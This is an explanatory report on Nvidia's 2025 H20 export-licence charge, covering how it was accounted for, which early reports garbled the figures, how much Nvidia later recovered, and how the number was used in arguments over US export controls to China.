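# Nvidia's $5.5 billion H20 charge and the argument over export controls

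## April 2025: the licence rule and Nvidia's filing

On 15 April 2025 Nvidia, the American company whose processors run much of the world's artificial intelligence, told investors to expect up to about $5.5 billion in charges because of a new US export rule. The rule required a government licence to sell China the H20, a data-centre AI chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Nvidia, its supporters and Chinese media later used the figure as evidence that export controls hurt American firms more than they hurt China. Whether it supports that claim depends first on what Nvidia included in the figure, which much of the early coverage got wrong.

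Under a licence requirement, a company can still export a product if the government gives permission, though the government may refuse. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides.

### A chip built to fit the limits

The US government put broad limits on AI chip sales to China in October 2022. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee describes two thresholds, one for total processing power and one for interconnect speed, which is how fast chips pass data to each other. Nvidia responded by making versions of its A100 and H100 chips with the interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and selling them in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

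BIS closed that route in October 2023 by replacing the interconnect test with limits based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. Total processing performance, the main measure, is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023), a chip was over the limit if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

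The H20, which Nvidia announced the next month, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a score of 2,368, about 1% under the limit. If it uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, its density is about 2.9, which is also under the limit for density.

Neither test covered memory. An AI chip keeps a model's parameters in fast memory stacked beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the two. Nvidia gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100 had.

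| | H20 | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | 148 | about 990 |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20's speed and link figures come from *The H20 Problem*, a policy paper by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H20's memory figures come from Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The H100's speed and memory figures come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The often-quoted figure of 1,979 for the H100's 16-bit speed assumes a shortcut called sparsity. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, users should halve that figure when they are not using sparsity.

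The H20 has roughly 15% of the H100's computing speed and about 20% more memory bandwidth. This makes it poorly suited to training a model, which takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, but it can be well suited to inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again while doing fairly little arithmetic on them.

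*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) puts the H20's ratio of peak 8-bit speed to memory bandwidth at 74 operations per byte (296 trillion operations per second divided by 4.0 terabytes per second). The H100's ratio is about 590. When a job needs fewer than 74 operations for each byte it reads, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20's lower computing speed makes little difference. Generating an answer usually falls below that level, but processing the user's prompt falls far above it, and the H20 is weak at that step.

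In November 2023, before mass production had begun, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that one of Nvidia's new China chips would outperform the H100 by more than 20% at language-model inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also says the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at peak, and has 25% less delay between tokens when serving few requests at once. The 20% advantage almost exactly matches the difference in the two chips' memory bandwidths, as one would expect if memory is the bottleneck, but it may not hold for all inference. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) calls the H20 highly competitive for its price on "some inference workloads", which seems about right.

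### The notice, the rule and the filing

The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 now needed a licence. NPR reported the same day that the administration had backed off a crackdown on the chip after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. On 14 April officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages on 15 April in its *Form 8-K* (2025), signed by Colette Kress, the chief financial officer. US-listed companies file this type of report when something important happens between quarterly results.

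The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Washington was now restricting chips based on the features that Nvidia had kept in the H20. Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that a Commerce Department spokesperson said the requirement also covered the MI308, made by Nvidia's rival AMD.

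The licence rule covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the "D:5" countries, which are under a US arms embargo. Nvidia also needed a licence to sell to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the rule by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary.

The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. The US had already restricted chips bound for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, even chips that were otherwise legal to sell. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops in double precision or 200 in single precision within 41,600 cubic feet (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second).

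In a paper published on the day of the filing, the Institute for Progress calculated that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s would cross the threshold. Chinese firms had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth, or some 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. To stay legal, they would have had to split the chips among nearly 500 separate clusters, which no company would do for efficiency. The 2,700 figure is somewhat low because it counts the H20's speed in TF32, a reduced-precision format, as single precision. The argument still holds at the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed, which raises the threshold to nearer 4,500 chips and reduces the number of clusters to about 290.

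The think tank's evidence of past breaches is more circumstantial. Tencent had indicated that it used H20s in training its Hunyuan-Large model. Training it on fewer than 2,700 chips would have taken at least four months, but Tencent never disclosed how long it took. According to an editor's note later added to the paper, the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violate the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia reported only that the licence requirement addressed a risk.

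In the filing, Nvidia said it expected its first-quarter results to include "up to approximately $5.5 billion of charges" tied to the H20, for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. This was a forecast, as the quarter had twelve days left. Six weeks later, the company booked a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It did not estimate the sales it might lose, and it declined to comment beyond the filing.

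### What a charge counts

A charge is a cost that a company records in its accounts and that lowers its reported profit for the period. An invented example shows what Nvidia's charge included. A firm makes umbrellas printed for a festival abroad. Its warehouse holds finished umbrellas that cost $100 to make, and it has signed a contract that it cannot cancel to buy another $50 of printed cloth. It expects to sell the whole lot for $300, but then its government stops the shipment.

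The umbrellas will sell for only $20 at home, so the firm lowers their value in its books from $100 to $20, an inventory write-down of $80. It still has to pay $50 for the useless cloth, which is a purchase obligation (called "purchase commitments" in Nvidia's filing). The total charge is $130. Reserves are amounts a company sets aside in its accounts for losses like these that it expects but has not yet settled.

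The $300 is lost revenue, an estimate of the sales the firm would have made without the rule. It does not appear in the accounts as a cost. Without the rule, the firm would have spent $150 on umbrellas and cloth to earn $300, making a profit of $150. With the rule it loses $130, so it is $280 worse off. Adding the $300 to the $130 charge gives $430, which overstates the loss because it ignores the $150 the firm would have spent to earn that revenue.

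The size of a charge therefore depends heavily on how much stock a company holds and has on order when the rule arrives. A firm that had built nothing in advance could lose a whole market without booking a charge.

### How early reports garbled the filing

Several outlets confused the charge with lost revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) makes the error in its headline, although the article correctly describes charges. Notebookcheck reported that the curbs could affect Nvidia's revenue by $5.5 billion, then quoted the filing's sentence about charges. The AI newsletter item *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* also describes a $5.5 billion loss "in revenue". A week after the filing, Kahn (2025), in *Trump’s restrictions on Nvidia’s China sales may not be enough*, blended the two by describing a charge taken to account for lost sales.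 In July, editors corrected Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025), partly to clarify the potential effect on revenue.

Mistaking the $5.5 billion charge for the value of the Chinese market makes the lost business look smaller than it was. Estimates of Nvidia's H20 sales in 2024 ran from $12 billion to $15 billion, more than twice that amount.

TechRadar's *Nvidia says US chip tariffs mean it faces multi-billion dollar hit* wrongly called the export licence rule a tariff, which is a tax on imports. The article also listed the "D5 countries" as the United Kingdom, South Korea, Estonia, New Zealand and Israel, probably because those five founded a group of digitally minded governments once known as the Digital 5. In BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list of country groups, D:5 is headed "U.S. Arms Embargoed Countries", and Britain,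 South Korea, Estonia and New Zealand do not appear anywhere in Group D. heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* explained the term correctly, with Iran, North Korea and Russia among its examples.

Some smaller errors are still circulating. SiliconANGLE reported that the H20 had less bandwidth and slower interconnection than Nvidia's H100 and H200. Both comparisons are wrong for the H100, and they obscure why the new rule singled out bandwidth. A Congressional Research Service table dates the H20 control to May 2025, a month late. Many reports also followed Lim (2025), in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, in calling the rule a ban. That is an inaccurate description of the text, but it was a reasonable guess at the effect, since nobody knew in April whether the government would grant any licences.

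### Orders and share prices

Chinese companies had little interest in the H20 at first. Early in 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released cheap, capable models, and demand for chips to run them rose sharply. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, all increased their orders, Nellis and Freifeld reported. Some of this may have been stockpiling. According to heise online, many people expected the new administration to restrict the chip. The reported $16 billion of orders would have more than doubled the number of H20s in China.

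It is not entirely clear how much of that $16 billion Nvidia stood to lose. The Institute for Progress argued that Nvidia was short of manufacturing capacity, not customers, so production meant for China could go to buyers elsewhere. That may be true of chips not yet made, but not of finished H20s in a warehouse, which are what an inventory write-down covers.

Nvidia's shares fell about 6% in after-hours trading on 15 April, and AMD's fell about 7%. In Asia the next day, Lim reported falls of 2.5% at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, and 3.9% at the memory maker SK Hynix. Hong Kong's Hang Seng index lost around 1.9%, though it is hard to know how much of that was due to the H20, because a trade war was also under way. TechRadar put Nvidia's market value at $2.737 trillion. Six per cent of that is over $160 billion, about thirty times the charge, so investors were probably reacting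 more to the prospect of lower sales in China, and perhaps to the risk of further controls, than to the cost of unsold stock.

Marc Einstein, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Lim that Nvidia was strong enough outside China to avoid lasting damage from the rule. But he warned that the controls would "hasten China's desire for more sophisticated domestic semiconductors."

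## May 2025 onwards: what Nvidia booked and what it recovered

On 28 May 2025, Nvidia reported an H20 charge of $4,538 million for the quarter that ended on 27 April. That was $962 million, or about 17%, below the figure it had given investors in April.

### Why the charge came in lower

The April forecast was an upper limit, so a lower final figure did not contradict it. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held the same day, Kress told analysts that the charge was smaller than expected because Nvidia was able to reuse certain materials.

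*Nvidia's chips are among the world's hottest commodities* (Sternlicht, 2025) treated the whole difference, about $1 billion, as salvaged H20 inventory. That may be right, but Kress did not give a figure for the reuse, and she spoke of materials, not chips. Presumably these were components that Nvidia had not yet built into H20s and could use in other products.

Nvidia was left with inventory and purchase obligations for orders it had received before 9 April. Kress complained that the rule included no grace period for selling existing stock. Nvidia had been selling H20s quickly, and with a few months' notice it could probably have sold most of the finished ones and cancelled some of its supply orders, so the $4.5 billion charge was partly due to how suddenly the rule took effect.

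### The effect on the quarter

Nvidia counts inventory write-downs as part of its cost of sales, so the charge reduced its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold. The charge was 10.3% of the quarter's revenue of $44,062 million. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 61.0%, which would have been 71.3% without the charge.

Both percentages are "non-GAAP" figures, which leave out some costs that US accounting rules (GAAP) require companies to include, such as paying employees in shares. Under GAAP the margin was 60.5%. Nvidia's ordinary non-GAAP figures include the H20 charge, and the company published the 71.3% separately to show the margin without it.

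The charge also reduced Nvidia's tax by $797 million, according to the company's results for the following quarter (Nvidia, 2025). That brings the after-tax cost down to $3,741 million, or 15 cents a share on about 24.6 billion shares. Nvidia reported non-GAAP earnings of $0.81 a share and would have reported $0.96 without the charge.

Net income under GAAP was $18.8 billion, 26% more than a year earlier but 15% less than in the previous quarter. Without the charge, it would have been about $22.5 billion after tax, slightly more than the previous quarter's $22.1 billion, so the charge explains the entire fall. Sternlicht judged the short-term impact on Nvidia to be minimal. That seems a little generous, since the charge cut the quarter's profit by about a sixth, although Nvidia bore it only once.

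Arash Azadegan, a supply chain professor at Rutgers Business School, told Sternlicht that suppliers such as TSMC, Samsung and Micron might suffer more than Nvidia. But the charge includes purchase obligations that Nvidia still has to honour, so Nvidia probably bears more of the loss on orders already placed. The suppliers' risk was losing the orders Nvidia would otherwise have placed later.

### Four figures for one chip

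Nvidia's May results contained four large H20 figures, and only one of them is the charge.

| Amount | What it measures | Where it appears in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | H20 sales in the quarter before the rule took effect on 9 April | Revenue |
| $4.5 billion | Excess H20 inventory and purchase obligations | Cost of sales |
| $2.5 billion | Further H20 sales that Nvidia could not ship by 27 April | Nowhere |
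| $8.0 billion | H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose between 28 April and 27 July | Nowhere |

The $4.6 billion is revenue Nvidia earned from H20s in about ten weeks, not a loss. It is easy to confuse with the charge only because the two amounts happen to be close.

The $2.5 billion and the $8 billion are both sales Nvidia did not make, so it did not book either amount, although Sternlicht wrote that it "booked a $2.5 billion loss in first quarter revenue". The $8 billion is even more speculative because it was part of a forecast. Nvidia told investors to expect revenue of about $45 billion in the next quarter, and said this reflected a loss of roughly $8 billion in H20 sales.

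Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China that quarter. No one can check whether they would otherwise have bought $8 billion worth, but the amount is plausible because Nvidia had sold or been ready to ship $7.1 billion worth in the previous quarter.

The charge and the lost revenue overlap, so adding them to get $15 billion counts some of the damage twice. The size of the overlap depends on whether Nvidia had already made the chips. Take a finished H20 with a price of $12,000 that cost $4,000 to make (the cost is invented). If the rule stops the sale and nobody else wants the chip, Nvidia loses the $4,000 it spent and the $8,000 profit it would have made. Together these equal the $12,000 in lost revenue, which therefore already includes the $4,000 write-down.

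Now suppose Nvidia had not yet made the chip or ordered any parts for it. It never spends the $4,000, so it has nothing to write down and loses only the $8,000 profit it would have made. Even the lost revenue alone therefore overstates the damage.

Nvidia put its lost revenue over the two quarters at $10.5 billion. If all of the written-down stock was meant for those sales, that is the most the rule could have cost Nvidia over that period before tax, and the true cost was lower by whatever amount Nvidia had not yet committed to making the chips. But some of the stock could have been for orders that Nvidia planned to fill after July, in which case the write-down was an early sign of losses in later quarters.

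### "Cannot be sold or repurposed"

On the May call Kress told analysts that the H20 "does not have a market outside of China". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, described the stock as "inventory that cannot be sold or repurposed", and said that Nvidia could not cut the design down any further to comply with the new rule. (The materials that Nvidia had managed to reuse were not part of the $4.5 billion, so Huang and Kress were not contradicting each other.)

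Most of the people Sternlicht interviewed agreed. Azadegan thought the chip would not fit anywhere else without expensive changes. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, said the H20 was going to China because everyone else "would choose something better", and that selling it elsewhere at a large discount could take sales from Nvidia's better chips. Alan Amling, a supply chain professor at the University of Tennessee, expected the chips to end up in a landfill. Harsh Kumar of the investment bank Piper Sandler was more hopeful and thought Washington might still let Nvidia sell them to China.

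Sternlicht also suggested that the tax benefit of writing off the chips could match or exceed what Nvidia would gain by selling them cheaply, but this is wrong because selling at a loss also reduces tax. At the rate implied by Nvidia's figures, scrapping a chip that cost $4,000 saves about $700 in tax. Selling it for $1,000 saves about $530 in tax on the $3,000 loss, so Nvidia gets about $1,530 in total. A company might still prefer to scrap its stock to protect the prices of its other products, as Bryson suggested.

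In August 2025 Nvidia reported that it had sold about $650 million of H20s to an unnamed customer outside China. The sale took place in the quarter from 28 April to 27 July, the same quarter in which Kress and Huang had ruled out a market for the chip there.

The sale added $650 million to revenue and produced a $180 million reserve release, which lowered costs. A reserve release is an accounting gain that a company records when it sells or uses goods it has already written down. Nvidia had counted the cost of these chips in the spring, so it did not have to count it again when it sold them in the summer. Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*, mistakenly described the $180 million as a benefit to the "topline", meaning revenue.

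The release is much smaller than the sale because it reflects what the chips cost Nvidia, not what the customer paid. If Nvidia had written all of them down to zero, they cost about 28% of their selling price. That would be a gross margin of 72%, almost the same as Nvidia's margin on everything else it sold that quarter, and would suggest that the customer did not get a steep discount. This is only a guess, since some of the chips may not have come from the written-down stock.

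The release reduced the net H20 charge to $4,358 million, so Nvidia had recovered about 4% of what it booked in May. Nvidia was wrong to say that the H20 had no market outside China, but the market it found was small. The $650 million in sales was about 8% of the sales Nvidia had expected to lose in that quarter.

### Later quarters

Nvidia's best chance of a larger recovery was to sell H20s in China. The US government granted some H20 licences in August 2025, and Nvidia estimated that it could ship between $2 billion and $5 billion worth in the quarter to October if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, Paoli reported. It left these sales out of its official forecast. Nvidia described its H20 sales that quarter as "insignificant", and TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4* put them at $50 million.

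In its annual report for fiscal year 2026, which ended in January 2026, Nvidia put its total revenue under the August licences at approximately $60 million, or 3% of the low end of its estimate (*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*). A footnote to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* describes H20 charges and releases as insignificant in both the third and fourth quarters. About 96% of the charge therefore remained at the end of the fiscal year.

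According to the annual report, Nvidia released $1.5 billion of inventory provisions across all its products during the year. The only sizeable H20 release in that total was the $180 million from the summer.

Companies that order chips many months ahead regularly end up with stock they cannot sell. The same passage lists $3.7 billion of provisions for this in fiscal year 2025, when Nvidia had no H20 charge, and $7.2 billion in fiscal year 2026, including the $4.5 billion for the H20. The H20 charge dominated a single quarter, but over the whole year provisions, after releases, reduced Nvidia's gross margin by 2.6 percentage points, only slightly more than the 2.3 points of the year before, because revenue had grown so much.

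Nvidia has since taken another charge on a chip meant for China, the H200, which is more powerful than the H20. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) disclosed a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of fiscal year 2027 for excess H200 inventory and purchase obligations. This time the US government had granted export licences, and Nvidia attributed the weak sales to Chinese government restrictions. The charge was about 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue for those six months.

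The July 2026 report also shows that Nvidia's releases across all products came to $280 million for the half-year. Even if all of that had come from H20s, which is very unlikely, Nvidia would have recovered about $460 million of the H20 charge between May 2025 and July 2026, or 10%, plus whatever insignificant amounts it recorded in late 2025. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, down 0.2 points from the quarter before, so a new charge on the scale of the one in 2025 is unlikely in that quarter.

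In November 2026 the press reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Reuters could not determine exactly which issues the SEC was examining, according to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026). Neither *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026) nor *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026) connects the inquiry to the H20.

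## How Nvidia, its supporters and Chinese media used the figure

People used Nvidia's charge to support two claims that are easy to confuse. The charge is good evidence that export controls cost American firms money. It does not show by itself that the controls cost American firms more than they cost China, because Nvidia's accounts contain no information about China's losses. Anyone making that stronger claim also has to argue that China lost little.

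### Huang and Kress in May 2025

On 6 May Huang told CNBC that China would probably be a $50 billion market within two or three years, and that missing it would be "a tremendous loss" for an American company. *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'* (Lim, 2025) reported the remark alongside the $5.5 billion charge, though Huang was talking about future sales. AMD, another American chipmaker, said the same day that the new controls would reduce its revenue by $1.5 billion.

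Huang gave a longer list of losses in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), published on 19 May. He said Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion, walked away from $15 billion of sales and forgone probably $3 billion in taxes. He added that no company had ever written off so much inventory. But the $5.5 billion was still a forecast, and it covered purchase obligations as well as inventory.

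The tax estimate also looks too high because it is 20% of the lost sales, and companies pay tax on profit. If the H20 earned a margin of about 70%, close to Nvidia's average, $15 billion of sales would have produced about $10.5 billion of profit. At the 16.5% tax rate that Nvidia forecast for the next quarter, the tax on that profit would have been about $1.7 billion.

Huang did not say which months the $15 billion covered. When an analyst raised the figure on the 28 May earnings call, Kress listed the $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia could not ship in the spring and the $8 billion it had planned to sell by late July. She said there were further orders after that, and that the write-down took them into account. If Huang was counting the same orders, about $4.5 billion of his $15 billion fell after July. That amount matches the size of the charge, presumably by coincidence. *Nvidia drives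 AI boom forward despite Trump-era tariff headwinds* (Estrada, 2025) wrongly attributed the $15 billion to earlier rounds of restrictions.

Huang came closest to the stronger claim on 21 May, at the Computex trade show in Taiwan. According to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *"Export control was a failure"* (2025), he said the H20 write-off was "as big as many semiconductor companies". He also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that "we left a lot of revenue, and nothing changed". He concluded that export control was a failure. The fall in market share happened under all the controls since 2022, so it does not measure the effect of the H20 rule, which was then six weeks old.

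Newsio's *Jensen Huang says U.S. chip restrictions have cut Nvidia’s China market share* (2025) reported that Huang warned of more damage to American business than to China. That comparison is not in the Tom's Hardware transcript, which is incomplete, but it is a fair paraphrase of "nothing changed", since a policy that costs Nvidia billions and changes nothing in China must hurt Nvidia more.

Huang and Kress made their fullest argument on the 28 May call, by which time the charge was $4.5 billion. Kress said that losing access to China would "benefit our foreign competitors in China and worldwide". Huang said that the $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed to US industry" and that "China's AI moves on with or without US chips". He argued that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only make them stronger abroad. *Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite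 US export controls* (2025), AFP's account of the call in the Inquirer, quotes him as saying the market was "effectively closed to us", which would make it a complaint about Nvidia alone.

Huang's larger concern was the "platform", meaning Nvidia's chips together with CUDA, the software that developers use to program them. He had told Stratechery that a platform with more users attracts more developers, who write better applications, which attract more users. Huang said half of the world's AI researchers were in China. He thought that if they had to build on Huawei's chips, their work would help Huawei's platform spread to other countries.

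The $50 billion figure is less certain than Huang and Kress made it sound. On 6 May Huang said the market would reach that size in two or three years, on 19 May he called it the market's annual size, and on 21 May he gave it as his guess for 2026. Kress said on 28 May that the market would grow to that size. The figure was also an estimate of the whole market, which Nvidia would have had to share with Chinese rivals.

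Nvidia has also made the stronger claim as a company. According to Tom's Hardware, its position was that the H20 controls had not stopped China's AI progress and had only stifled American economic and technology leadership. Huang was more careful in October 2025, when he warned that what harms China can often harm the US as well, as Jason Ma (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*. His warning implies that the controls do harm China, which is hard to reconcile with "nothing changed".

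### Supporters in Washington and on Wall Street

On 5 May 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, cited Nvidia's "$5.5 billion financial hit" in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. ITIF argued that the American market is too small to pay for developing each new generation of chips, so firms that lose foreign sales have less to invest. It also objected that the government was penalising Nvidia for designing a chip that complied with the rules.

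ITIF called cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". This weighs the policy's harm to the United States against its benefit to the United States, so the policy could fail the test even if it hurt China far more than it hurt American firms. ITIF weakened its case by describing the H20 as comparable to the H100, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed. If the two chips were comparable, the argument for restricting the H20 would be stronger.

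Other supporters made similar arguments without relying on the charge. In April, analysts at the investment firm Bernstein said that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and that the H20 already performed well below Chinese alternatives, according to Benzinga. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' rush to order the H20. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued in August that depriving China of American chips would push it to develop its own more effectively.

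The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a closed-door meeting with Huang on 1 May. DW (2025), citing Reuters, reported a senior committee official's worry that a popular Chinese model optimised for Huawei's chips could create worldwide demand for them. This worry is very close to Huang's argument about platforms, but it does not depend on how much Nvidia lost.

The April figure stayed in use after Nvidia replaced it. On 15 July, an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) mentioned the $5.5 billion in the same sentence as lobbying by Huang and other technology leaders to reverse the restrictions.

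### Chinese media and the Chinese government

Chinese news reports of the charge were about as accurate as Western ones. Laoyaoba, a Chinese-language trade news site, correctly said that the charge covered inventory, purchase commitments and reserves, and also reported the Institute for Progress's argument for restricting the chip. City News Service's *Nvidia CEO in China as US tech curbs, trade war threaten sales* (2025) correctly called the charge an "earnings hit". Yicai Global described it as lost quarterly revenue and blamed tariffs, repeating two mistakes that Western outlets had made. On 20 May, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says H20 Chip Ban Could Lead to $15 Billion Loss* (Li, 2025) relayed Huang's figures from the Stratechery interview.

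Opinion writers relied more on Huang's words than on the charge. Shine's *Why Nvidia is blasting US export controls as a failure*, published in Shanghai on 22 May, quoted Huang's Computex remarks and concluded that Nvidia was "the biggest loser" from American policy. The only figure it gave was "billions in market share". Frank Yang (2025) wrote in *Of chips and the chip on U.S. shoulders*, a July piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, that according to Huang, closing off China "will only hurt U.S. tech companies". The figure Yang used was the $17 billion that Nvidia had earned in China in its last full year, 13% of its revenue.

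China Daily followed the same pattern. Its 21 April commentary, *Testing times for US* (2025), took Huang's visit to Beijing as proof of how much Nvidia needed the Chinese market. Ma Si's news report of the Computex remarks, *US gov AI chip export controls fail, says Nvidia chief* (2025), led with the word "failure" and gave the fall in market share. In July, Djoomart Otorbaev's *US chip restrictions backfiring* (2025) cited the $8 billion of sales that Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter, but accepted that the US still had a significant lead in AI chips. These writers probably found an American chief executive's criticism of American policy more useful than a charge in Nvidia's accounts.

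A wider survey, Exovera's *Chinese Views on BIS Licensing Requirements for NVIDIA H20 Chips* (2025), found that Chinese coverage focused on what the rule would do for China's own chip industry. Several articles also predicted harm to Nvidia. One on Sina Finance said that 1.5 million of CUDA's 4.3 million developers were Chinese, and that Nvidia would suffer huge losses without them. CE Weekly, a magazine under the Communist Party's People's Daily, warned that China might retaliate by restricting the rare earth minerals needed to make chips. Fewer reports said that Chinese companies still relied on foreign chips. Exovera withholds its list of sources, so it is hard to tell how representative its examples are.

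Chinese officials mostly objected to the controls on principle. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on April 16, 2025*, the ministry's published English transcript from the day after Nvidia's filing, does not mention Nvidia or the H20. That week Vice Premier He Lifeng told Huang that China welcomed American companies, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Fortune. On 19 May the commerce ministry called American chip policy "overreaching", according to Newsio. When Washington agreed in July to let H20 sales resume, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed "politicizing and weaponizing trade and tech issues", according to Techzine's *Nvidia has permission to sell H20 AI chips in China*.

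Chinese media were still making the argument in November 2026. In *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, published in the state-run Global Times, Ma Tong (2026) quoted He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. He Weiwen said that broader restrictions could cut American chipmakers' sales while speeding up China's development of alternatives, and that Nvidia had lost a long-standing advocate of access to China with Huang's recent departure. Ma also reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, and quoted China's foreign ministry, which called new limits on Chinese firms' remote use of American chips "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

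Speakers who cited the $5.5 billion figure mostly made the weaker claim, sometimes adding that Chinese rivals would gain. Those who made the stronger claim tended to cite other numbers or none.

| Date | Speaker | Figure used | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | ITIF | $5.5 billion charge | Weaker, plus gains for Chinese rivals |
| 6 May 2025 | Huang, on CNBC | $50 billion future market | Weaker |
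| 19 May 2025 | Huang, to Stratechery | $5.5 billion charge, $15 billion of lost sales | Weaker, plus gains for Chinese rivals |
| 21 May 2025 | Huang, at Computex | "Multiple billions" written off | Stronger, in effect |
| 22 May 2025 | Shine | "Billions in market share" | Stronger |
| 28 May 2025 | Huang and Kress, on the earnings call | $4.5 billion charge, $50 billion market | Weaker, plus gains for Chinese rivals |
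| 2 July 2025 | Otorbaev, in China Daily | $8 billion of lost sales | Weaker, plus gains for Chinese rivals |
| 19 July 2025 | Frank Yang, for CGTN | $17 billion of yearly China revenue | Stronger, attributed to Huang |
| 21 November 2026 | He Weiwen, in the Global Times | None | Weaker, plus gains for Chinese rivals |

### The argument and the replies

The case for the stronger claim goes roughly like this:

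1. The H20 rule cost Nvidia billions of dollars.
2. Nvidia's loss is also a loss for the United States.
3. China's AI industry carries on without American chips.
4. Chinese chipmakers take the sales that Nvidia loses and become stronger rivals.

From these it is supposed to follow that the controls hurt American firms more than they hurt China.

The Institute for Progress, the think tank that Nellis and Freifeld quoted in April, argued for the restriction on security grounds. It suspected both Tencent and DeepSeek of breaking the supercomputer rules, DeepSeek with the machine that trained its V3 model. The Commerce Department also defended the rule as a matter of "national and economic security". On this view, Nvidia's losses are a cost of the policy and don't show by themselves whether it is worthwhile.

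ITIF seems to accept this in part. It supports controls on chipmaking equipment even though it admits they impose "real costs" on American toolmakers, because it thinks "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It argues that restricting chips also fails as a security policy because it speeds up China's chip industry. Huang similarly argues that American leadership in AI depends on the world using American platforms. If they are right, the rule is bad because of its effect on China rather than the charge.

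Kress criticized the government for not giving Nvidia a grace period, but her complaint also makes the charge weaker evidence against export controls in general, because part of the cost came from the rule's timing. Her best counterargument, from the same May call, is that the "bigger issue" was the market Nvidia could no longer serve. That is probably true, but it relies on a forecast rather than a cost recorded in the accounts.

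The Institute for Progress argued that Nvidia was short of manufacturing capacity. If so, a chip that Nvidia does not make for China frees capacity for one it can sell elsewhere, and it loses only the difference in profit between the two. The Vibes (2025), citing The Information, reported that H20 orders in early 2025 far exceeded what Nvidia could produce. On the May call, Huang said Nvidia would like to meet all the demand for inference and was on track to meet "most of it", which also suggests a shortage.

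Nvidia's side has two answers. The first is that a shortage in 2025 need not last, since Huang said on the call that Nvidia was expanding its supply chain, and a larger market could mean more chips in total over several years. The second and more important is that American buyers can replace the revenue from Chinese buyers, but not the Chinese developers who would have learned CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Losing those developers is a serious concern, but a write-down of unsold stock does not measure that loss.

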